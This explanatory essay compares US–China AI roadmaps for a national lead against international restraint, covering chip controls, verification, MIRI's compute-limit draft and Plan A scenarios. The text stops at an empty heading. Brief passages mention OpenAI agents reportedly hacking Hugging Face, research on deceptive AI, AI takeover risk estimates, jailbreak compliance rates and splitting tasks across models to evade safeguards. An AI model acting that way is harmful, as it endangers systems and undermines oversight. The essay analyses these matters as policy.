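# How AI roadmaps for a national lead and for international restraint conflict in their early steps

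## Two kinds of AI roadmap and how their early steps can conflict

An AI roadmap is a plan that names an end state for the development of artificial intelligence and lays out steps toward it. The roadmaps discussed here concern systems that would match or outperform human experts at nearly all mental work, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, at higher levels of ability, superintelligence. The United States and China are the main contenders to build such systems. Some roadmaps aim for a decisive and durable lead for the United States and its allies, while others aim for an international agreement to slow or limit the technology. Much of the conflict between these goals starts with steps due this year or next. For instance, a rule that cuts China off from American chips may help preserve a lead, but it may also make Beijing less willing to let foreign inspectors count the chips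 it has.

### Planning backward from a goal

Backward planning starts from a goal, whereas most planning starts from the present and asks what comes next. The planner asks what must be true just before anyone can reach the goal, then what must be true before that, and continues until the answer is something a person or a government could do now. Each intermediate condition is a milestone.

Researchers who study the future call this backcasting. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, trace the word to John B. Robinson, who coined "energy backcasting" in 1982 and credited the earlier work of the physicist Amory Lovins. Backcasters ask "how desirable futures can be attained," in Robinson's phrase, rather than what will happen, as forecasters do.

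Damsø and colleagues applied the method to the Danish Region of Zealand, with the goal of running the region entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Without intervention, demand would nearly double, from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, while the renewable sources they could quantify totaled 129. The region therefore can't reach the goal unless demand falls. Savings and efficiency measures could cut demand to 75 petajoules, so they become a milestone. The present-day task, to start saving energy, follows from comparing supply and demand four decades ahead.

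Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for changes that take 20 to 100 years. AI roadmaps often fit the whole sequence into a few years, which leaves much less time to notice that an early step was a mistake.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day backcasting exercise on AI that the research organization RAND and the Long Run Institute held in June 2024. The 12 participants, who included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, received two pictures of a flourishing world in 2045. They had to explain how society got there, including the key actions between 2025 and 2030 and the surprises that helped or got in the way. The organizers hoped that people who disagree about the ideal future might still find near-term policies compatible with several possible futures.

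That hope matters a great deal for AI roadmaps, but the workshop is weak evidence for it. It was a one-day pilot, and most of the participants already had ties to the organizers. The two futures differed mainly in how centralized society had become. In neither had one great power beaten another, so no participant had to plan toward a future that another was planning to prevent.

### A lead or an agreement

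A race-to-lead roadmap is a plan to give one country or alliance a large and lasting AI lead. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that AI will soon be strong enough to enable repression on an unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power among nations. It concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments and have limited time to set the conditions. The milestones on the way to a lasting lead include having more computing power than the rival can obtain and keeping secrets safe from theft by the rival. The most extreme version is what Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call a US National Project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over its development worldwide. Such a project would have to hold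 its lead, avoid war, keep its own systems under control and finally turn its AI advantage into a decisive advantage over everyone else. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that opposes this course, so the list of hurdles comes from critics, though they based the scenario on its proponents' writing.

A coordination roadmap is a plan whose goal is an international agreement that slows, limits or jointly manages advanced AI. The mildest form is pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. Barnett and Scher go further. They propose that the world first build an "Off Switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and later use it for a "Halt," a global moratorium that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could safely resume. A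 halt requires the power to enforce it, and enforcement requires knowing where the important chips are. That in turn requires governments to accept monitoring, which they are unlikely to do unless they share some view of the danger.

Barnett and Scher think the Off Switch is worth having even for people who doubt that AI will escape human control, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI work would also help against terrorism and geopolitical upheaval. If they are right, at least one coordination milestone would be useful to a government that does not intend to halt AI development.

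### Chips, weights and inspections

Both chains of reasoning depend on computing power, or compute, which in practice means access to the many thousands of specialized chips that developers use to train the most capable models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this access is the critical bottleneck. Access is also expensive. Chan's testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), compares the Chinese firm Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

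Chip export controls are legal limits on selling advanced AI chips, and the tools that make them, to a given country. The United States imposed its main controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later.

Training an AI model on chips produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. This creates interest in lab hardening, which means securing AI developers against theft and sabotage, up to and including attacks by leading states. Many Chinese firms publish their weights for anyone to download, while the weights of most top American models are not public.

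Guarding a closed model's weights closes only one of several leaks, because a rival can also learn from the model without stealing them. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it only needs a way to query the stronger model in bulk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented such campaigns, some spread over networks of accounts to hide their origin. Chan told the committee that distillation improves a model only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories also make real advances of their own. He placed their best models several months or more behind the American frontier.

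Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Chips are easier to monitor than software because a warehouse full of them is hard to hide. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that AI may suit international governance like that used for nuclear technology if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor.

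Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are much more pessimistic in their chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look nearly identical, they argue, so an inspector who sees enough to check a promise also sees military and commercial secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's conventional forces, while one who reads a model's algorithms and training data may learn a lot. Their objection applies most strongly to inspections of the models themselves. Counting chips would expose fewer secrets but would also show less about what the chips are doing.

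Confidence-building measures are more modest steps, such as a hotline or an exchange of information, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. Chan recommends that Washington and Beijing consider common safety protocols and channels for reporting suspicious use of AI, even while they compete, partly because an attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models to evade the safeguards of each.

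The misreading that such measures guard against often starts with a security dilemma, in which one state arms or hardens itself to be safer, its rival feels less safe and responds in kind, and the first state ends up no better off. This can happen even when neither state wants a fight. Some precautions provoke this reaction much more than others. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a credible threat of military retaliation requires forces that can attack, which a rival has good reason to fear, whereas most ways of protecting data centers add little offensive power.

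### Four ways early steps conflict

Sequencing is the order in which steps are taken, and what each step makes possible or rules out later. Early steps from rival plans can conflict when they directly contradict each other, rule out each other's later steps, send signals that undermine each other, or compete for the same scarce resources.

The simplest conflict is a direct contradiction, where taking one step rules out the other. A government that conceals and armors its data centers so that no rival can strike them cannot also leave them exposed to guarantee its own good behavior. Mueller mentions deliberate exposure as one conceivable way to reassure China, but doubts it would be physically or politically easy to arrange for an industry as large and privately owned as the American one.

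Foreclosure takes longer to show, because both steps are possible today but one removes an option that the other plan will need later. The idea appeared in the same energy debates that produced backcasting. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) compared two 50-year paths for the United States, a "hard" one of giant centralized power plants and a "soft" one of efficiency and small renewable sources. It called them mutually exclusive because commitments to the hard path might foreclose the soft one. Lovins was then the British representative of the environmental group Friends of the Earth and was campaigning for the soft path, so a deadline for choosing suited his cause. In AI, export controls could have a similar effect, since they have spurred China to build its own chip industry, according to Chan's testimony. If China no longer needed foreign chips, a later agreement enforced through foreign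 suppliers could not constrain it. That option is eroding, but people dispute how fast, and Chan does not expect Chinese chips to match the best American ones individually for the foreseeable future.

The effect of a signal depends on what the rival believes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Launching a national crash program could therefore provoke an attack before the program had produced anything, even if it would never have delivered dominance. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of AGI, and he advises whoever is ahead not to oversell its military potential. He adds that racing hard can make it more difficult to reassure a rival, but restraint will not necessarily make a suspicious rival much less suspicious, because foreign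 audiences can usually find some act or remark that fits what they already believe.

The last kind of conflict arises when two plans are logically compatible but compete for limited time, people, money or political support. Lovins called this "logistical competition" and complained that nuclear power was absorbing the funds and skills that the soft path needed to make its parts work together. A president who spends a year rallying senators behind a crash program to beat China has less goodwill left to win the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty with China needs. Unlike a direct contradiction, this conflict eases with more staff or money. It gets worse when both plans assume that only a few years remain.

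A single measure can cause several of these problems at once. Chip export controls, for example, may remove a way to control chip supply later and also signal to Beijing that Washington means to keep it down. But Mueller counts "more than a few" measures that help one strategy without doing much harm to the others, and gives as examples the ability to trace covert attacks to their source and the ability to recover from them.

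### Three questions to ask of an early step

A step taken for one plan can also help the other if the other can use what it produces. Secure model weights are a likely example. A country cannot keep a lead if its rival copies the model, and a halt will not hold if copies of a dangerous model are in circulation. Barnett and Scher list weight security among the problems that a pause would have to solve. But whether security measures serve both plans depends largely on their design. A laboratory secured against spies may also keep out treaty inspectors unless it is designed to admit them.

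Reversing a step may not reverse its effects. A government can repeal an export rule quickly, but the repeal will not dismantle the factories that a rival built in response. Publishing model weights is even harder to undo, because nobody can recall the copies. Coordination plans may also be hard to reverse. A global authority set up in an emergency could outlive the emergency, and Barnett and Scher rate their own preferred course as carrying a moderate risk of locking in bad arrangements. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, but an expiry date makes a commitment easier to drop and so less reassuring to the other side.

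Steps differ in how much they depend on the rival's trust. Backup power and spare capacity make a data center harder to knock out whatever Beijing thinks of American intentions. A promise to share the benefits of AI after winning the race does depend on trust, since the rival would have to rely on it just when it had lost the means to enforce it. Other arrangements reduce the need for trust without removing it. Mueller advises keeping the benefits flowing for as long as the other side behaves, and writing agreements so that neither party gains much by walking out. Verification also reduces the need for trust, though a government needs some before it will let inspectors in.

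## Lead-first plans from Aschenbrenner and Anthropic

The best-known race-to-lead roadmap is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence by about 2030 and wanted the United States to have it years before China. Anthropic's *2028* paper, from May 2026, is less ambitious. It proposes tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI, so that American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. Neither plan rules out an agreement with Beijing, but both put the lead first, on the theory that China will bargain more willingly if it can't catch up.

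### Aschenbrenner's chain of steps

Aschenbrenner's plan ends with a nonproliferation regime that the United States leads and, if necessary, enforces. China would join because it had concluded that it could not win, which requires a long American lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, he puts a healthy lead at about two years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He argues that superintelligent researchers would compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could make a war just as lopsided. He thinks such a lead would let the United States defeat even a nuclear-armed state, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers.

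A two-year lead also gives the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner expects moments when nobody can be sure that the newest systems are under control. He wants the leader to be able to wait six months when that happens, or to shift much of its computing power to safety research. He thinks a leader only two months ahead would press on for fear of China.

He doubts that any private company could hold such a lead, so a government project comes before it in his plan. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter, he expects the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement closer to defense contracting than to nationalization. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allies would join through something like the Quebec Agreement,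 the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic work.

The most urgent steps protect the lead from theft. Aschenbrenner thought many Americans were complacent about China. Chinese factories could already make usable AI chips, though these perhaps cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. America's edge lay in its algorithms, which he thought might within a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. Spies could easily steal those algorithms, or copy the models' weights. He expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months, so he wanted the government and the labs to lock everything down before then. He also wanted companies to build their giant clusters in the United States,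 not in "dictatorships that offer easy money."

### A treaty he distrusts and an offer he would make

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty with China "fanciful," for a reason that would apply to any two well-informed rivals. A government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently, so each side would be tempted to cheat and afraid that the other would cheat first. In the arms control of the 1980s, he notes, the Americans and Soviets cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of warheads each, so a cheater could not have gained much. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be far less stable, like a world with no nuclear weapons, where a country that secretly built some could overmatch everyone else.

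Aschenbrenner would have the US make China an offer "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win." Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, it would get safety norms and a nonproliferation regime. He proposes a similar bargain for a wider group of countries, which would give up their own superintelligence projects in exchange for benefits and a promise that America would not use the technology offensively against them. His model is Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. That precedent fits smaller powers better than China, because the Soviet Union, America's main rival at the time, had tested its own bomb in 1949 and signed the treaty as a nuclear power.

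Aschenbrenner would make the offer at the most dangerous moment in his own account. He expects a limited period before the leader's advantage becomes permanent, during which everyone else has a strong incentive to disable its data centers. He wants the deal partly to prevent such an attack. But if Beijing learned that America was sure to win, it would also see that its time to act was running out, so the offer would have to persuade China very quickly.

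### How his forecasts have fared

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post on his dated forecasts, judges that by October 2026 the technical side of the essay had held up better than the politics. It rates him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

He also expected alarming demonstrations along the way, such as AI that hacks critical systems on its own. Anthropic says Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

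Washington has reacted less than he forecast. He thought the mood would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that officials would start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A congressional commission recommended one in late 2024. The government has not announced one, though the period he gave runs to 2028. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the United States has instead repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

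Aschenbrenner's forecasts about China are harder to judge. He saw a reasonable chance that China could make advanced chips at large scale within a few years. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese laboratories have still stayed fairly close to the frontier, and Anthropic attributes much of this to smuggled chips, chips in foreign data centers and distillation. Leaks have kept China close, as Aschenbrenner warned, but the ones Anthropic describes involve fake customer accounts and rented computers rather than stolen weights.

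### Anthropic's shorter route to a lead

Anthropic builds its plan on the chip advantage that Aschenbrenner thought China could overcome. It argues that a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back, and that the advantage compounds because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Its first request is to close the ways around existing controls, including smuggling and remote use of chips in Southeast Asian data centers. One study it cites estimates that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

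Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and to help American labs share information about them. Chip controls would help limit these attacks, since a lab needs a certain amount of compute even to copy a stronger model well. Anthropic also warns that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by putting them to work sooner, so it wants democracies to use AI widely at home and sell it abroad.

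In Anthropic's good scenario, Chinese labs can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage." It expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. It warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures.

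Anthropic's evidence is mostly about how careful Chinese developers are. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. US government testers found that a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These findings are good reasons to want safety talks, but they don't show whether Beijing would negotiate more seriously if it were further behind. Anthropic also doesn't say what terms it would offer, and it has a commercial interest in protecting the lead of models it sells.

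### What has to hold for strength to bring agreement

Both plans assume that strength makes agreement more likely. That is true only if the United States gets the lead, China recognizes it, and the U.S. government at the time trades it for a deal.

The US may find it difficult to get the lead without making China more dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that China can keep pace with an American project if its spies can get in, and has more reason to stop the project by force if they can't. Heavy security may also put off talented researchers, and gathering everything in a few guarded sites makes the project easier to destroy in one attack.

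A lead in models may also be worth less than it appears. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his ChinAI newsletter issue *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that general-purpose technologies take decades to transform economies and armies. Electricity changed militaries slowly, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, a rival that is 18 months behind has little reason to make concessions. Ding accepts that AI could break the pattern by speeding up its own development, and Anthropic and Aschenbrenner are both counting on something like that.

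China would probably see that it was behind. Analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expect Beijing to follow American progress closely and doubt that American security measures could prevent it. They think it matters more whether Beijing believes that American superintelligence would leave it powerless. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't give up much to avoid losing the race to it. According to the paper, influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale that far.

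The size of a lead is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues stress that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that current tests are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. Hardening labs makes this worse, because the secrecy that protects the lead also hides the evidence that would convince China of it.

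Whether the United States uses its lead for safety depends on who is in charge. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want a safety regime, while the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A six-month pause to make US systems safe would also use up half the lead, by Anthropic's lower figure of 12 months, and leave the United States with less to bargain with in negotiations.

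Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects an ongoing contest for advantage. That may be realistic, but it leaves the plan with no point at which the leader would offer a deal. In Anthropic's good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and each gain makes the next one easier. Aschenbrenner would have the leader offer a deal once victory is clear, but the leader decides when that is, and its position improves while it waits. He wants a deal to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attack by China, and that reason would weaken once the leader could defend itself against such an attack.

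### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They worry that Beijing may start racing because Americans keep insisting that it already is. In that case, a race-to-lead roadmap could do harm before anyone carries out its first step.

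Aschenbrenner has a partial reply, since he didn't claim China was already making an all-out effort. He expected it to begin one when trillion-dollar clusters and soaring revenues made the stakes obvious, whatever Americans said. Anthropic adds that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But a government can buy military AI without trying to reach superintelligence first, so this evidence doesn't settle whether China is trying to do so.

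Ding objects to the policy as much as the language. He thinks Anthropic's two scenarios leave out more likely ones, and he isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He also argues that stricter chip controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments come to rely on devices built into chips to verify an agreement. He concedes that the controls might still be justified, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge the damage to cooperation.

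### Refusal, attack and the Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make the most direct attack on Aschenbrenner's plan because they accept his premises. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this, then China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might risk a limited attack, using cyber operations or conventional weapons, to stop the project in time. An unenforceable promise of noninterference might do little to reassure China.

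They see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war. China could be unaware of what superintelligence means, but then there would be no rival to race against. America could hide its progress, which is hard when a project needs huge data centers and a lot of power. Or China could believe that it had a good chance of winning. In that case the race would be close, so America would not have the lead that Aschenbrenner wants in order to pause for safety work, and a lead that long would frighten China.

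Analysts disagree about how likely an attack is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though a game mostly shows what its players find plausible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter Geopolitics of AGI, points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also sees no obvious threshold for starting such a war and doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress would be reliable enough to justify one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might tempt a state to strike, and they too are skeptical that an attack is likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a nuclear-armed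 rival's seemingly harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

If China probably wouldn't attack, Aschenbrenner's plan is safer than its critics fear. But China could still keep building its own systems and reject an offer that would leave it dependent on American goodwill.

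Katzke and Futerman propose instead that countries agree to restraint before any of them is ahead, and they defend this with a simple game. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a country that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of its rival doing the same, so imperfect verification could be enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

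The result depends on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty is, in effect, that a country that races alone wins an enormous prize. If that prize were worth more than 10, each side would do better to race whatever the other did, the situation named in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or give a few people at home enough power to end democracy. Aschenbrenner takes the last danger seriously but thinks private companies would be worse guardians than a government answerable to Congress and the courts. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, he considers control a hard technical problem that researchers can probably solve. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites later research on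 deceptive behavior in AI systems as evidence against that optimism.

This argument applies less to Anthropic's plan. Katzke and Futerman say that pursuing a general technological advantage over China need not include a dash for superintelligence. A country could restrict chip sales and still agree not to build superintelligence. That leaves open whether China would sign such an agreement while the restrictions were in force.

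## Agreement-first plans from MIRI and the AI Futures Project

Two groups have drawn up detailed plans for a deal between the United States and China. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes Barnett and Scher, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released a scenario in July 2026 in which the two countries keep developing AI at a pace they set together. Under either plan, the United States would give up the lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want it to extend.

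### Counting chips to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the halt to last until researchers have learned to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and have succeeded at it for years. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits things that inspectors can count, mainly the computing power used to train a model. As in Barnett and Scher's earlier plan, enforcement starts with finding the chips.

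The limits apply to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. The draft would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its training code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would cover further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with public weights.

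The team set the limits low to leave a margin, because improving algorithms let a training run of a given size produce a more capable model each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the permitted training compute. The team describes its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

Members of the agreement would have to register any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Cheating with smaller clusters would be slow, because 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all its clusters above this threshold, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers.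 It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Inspectors would work on site at first, because the team expects secure monitoring devices inside the chips to take another two to five years to develop.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches below 100 to be quite difficult. Enforcing the threshold of 16 would therefore depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers inside each country, and a government that wanted to cheat would be in charge of finding its own hidden chips.

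The draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But these inspections require consensus on an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft explicitly protects from interference.

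### Limits on research and pressure on outsiders

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on training would not hold for long if research continued. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. The size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. A single discovery could also bring years of ordinary progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth.

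The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, that helps developers train it outside monitored sites, or that improves AI chips. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough that governments might be able to keep track of many of them. A handful of people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware would be much harder to catch.

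The draft would use export controls, as Anthropic's plan does, but against any state that refused to sign, cutting off its access to AI chips and the tools that make them. Chip sales between members would be approved by default. Each sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders could still rent computing power from members under monitoring, though the team would consider ending that too. If a state pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to other ways of disrupting its work.

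Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, can't easily join the agreement as a state. The team would copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What MIRI wants before anyone signs

Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to agree to any of this. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which require little of either government, and adding stronger commitments as concern grows. Research on verification could start immediately. They also want a draft agreement ready for when leaders decide to act.

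They don't want the United States to stop alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Delay would make the agreement harder to check because there would be more chips to find and the models would be more dangerous to use. In August 2025, the team judged that existing models didn't seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Once models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to know what each running copy was working on, which the team thinks would be much harder and might be impossible.

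### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project sorts the possible routes to AGI into four plans. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the group's blog, defines them mainly by who is in control and whether they have time to work on safety.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) sets out a closely matching scheme, with an additional Plan E in which hardly anyone works on the problem. Marsh calls the letters internal terms and doesn't credit Greenblatt, so it isn't clear who used them first. The two efforts were at least close. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi cites Greenblatt's forecasting record alongside Kokotajlo's when he introduces the people behind the AI Futures scenario.

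Plan A is an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow AI development. Greenblatt estimates that it would allow about ten years for safety work and puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent, compared with 75 percent under Plan E. These figures are one forecaster's judgment. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the full scenario for Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

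Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the deal would work. The two governments would order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power that large data centers use, and the group estimates they could find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips would go to licensed data centers, which the other country could audit with monitoring technology that would take a year or two to prepare. The two countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

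The AI Futures Project would rather continue developing AI than stop for decades as MIRI proposes, mainly because it doubts that an agreement would last that long. It also assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, and calculates that a country training AI on a hidden 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Advances in chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on a few scattered machines, which MIRI would address through its research ban. Astral Codex Ten favors some cheap measures to slow those advances but worries that stopping them entirely would take interventions that seem authoritarian.

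Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI Futures Project itself gives Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. The project also puts the odds that the deal would fail or be badly weakened in its first decade at about 48 percent. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. The scenario does assume a wise American president, though the project tried to make China act in its own interest. Beijing accepts the deal partly because it is behind and prefers a guaranteed tie to what it expects from the race.

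Plan B applies when the US government takes the danger seriously but has no strong agreement with China. The US would build a lead of at least a year and then "burn" it, using the time to have highly controllable AI systems do alignment research. The government would work with AI projects that cooperated and sabotage those that didn't, including Chinese ones. Greenblatt puts the available time at one to three years. Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months would fit in that range, but Plan B also requires a leader willing to use that lead for alignment research.

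Marsh thinks Plan B is much more dangerous than Plan A because it's unclear how the race would end. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on everyone else, or hand control to systems it didn't fully trust in order to win sooner. China might see either coming and escalate toward war. The two countries could still make a deal later, but it would be harder to verify after years of chip production under hostile conditions. Marsh also worries that the race would give leaders an excuse to keep the best models to themselves.

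Under Plan C, one or more companies that care somewhat about alignment lead the race with little government involvement. They try to get far enough ahead to slow down, and Greenblatt gives the leading company a lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, the leading company isn't concerned, and only a handful of its employees work on the risks. Marsh considers C and D the most likely plans and A the least likely.

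Marsh's early steps are meant to make Plan A possible and the other plans less dangerous. He wants Congress to create a temporary joint committee that could investigate AI companies and subpoena their leaders. He also wants Washington to start planning a narrow deal with China, in which each country would allow checks on its own large data centers but would not yet have to limit development. The government would build a register of AI chips and their owners, and pay engineers to develop a kit that lets a data center run approved models but not train new ones. AI companies will fight any deal that unplugs the chips they earn money from, and the kit would let them keep that income.

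### Where the early steps clash

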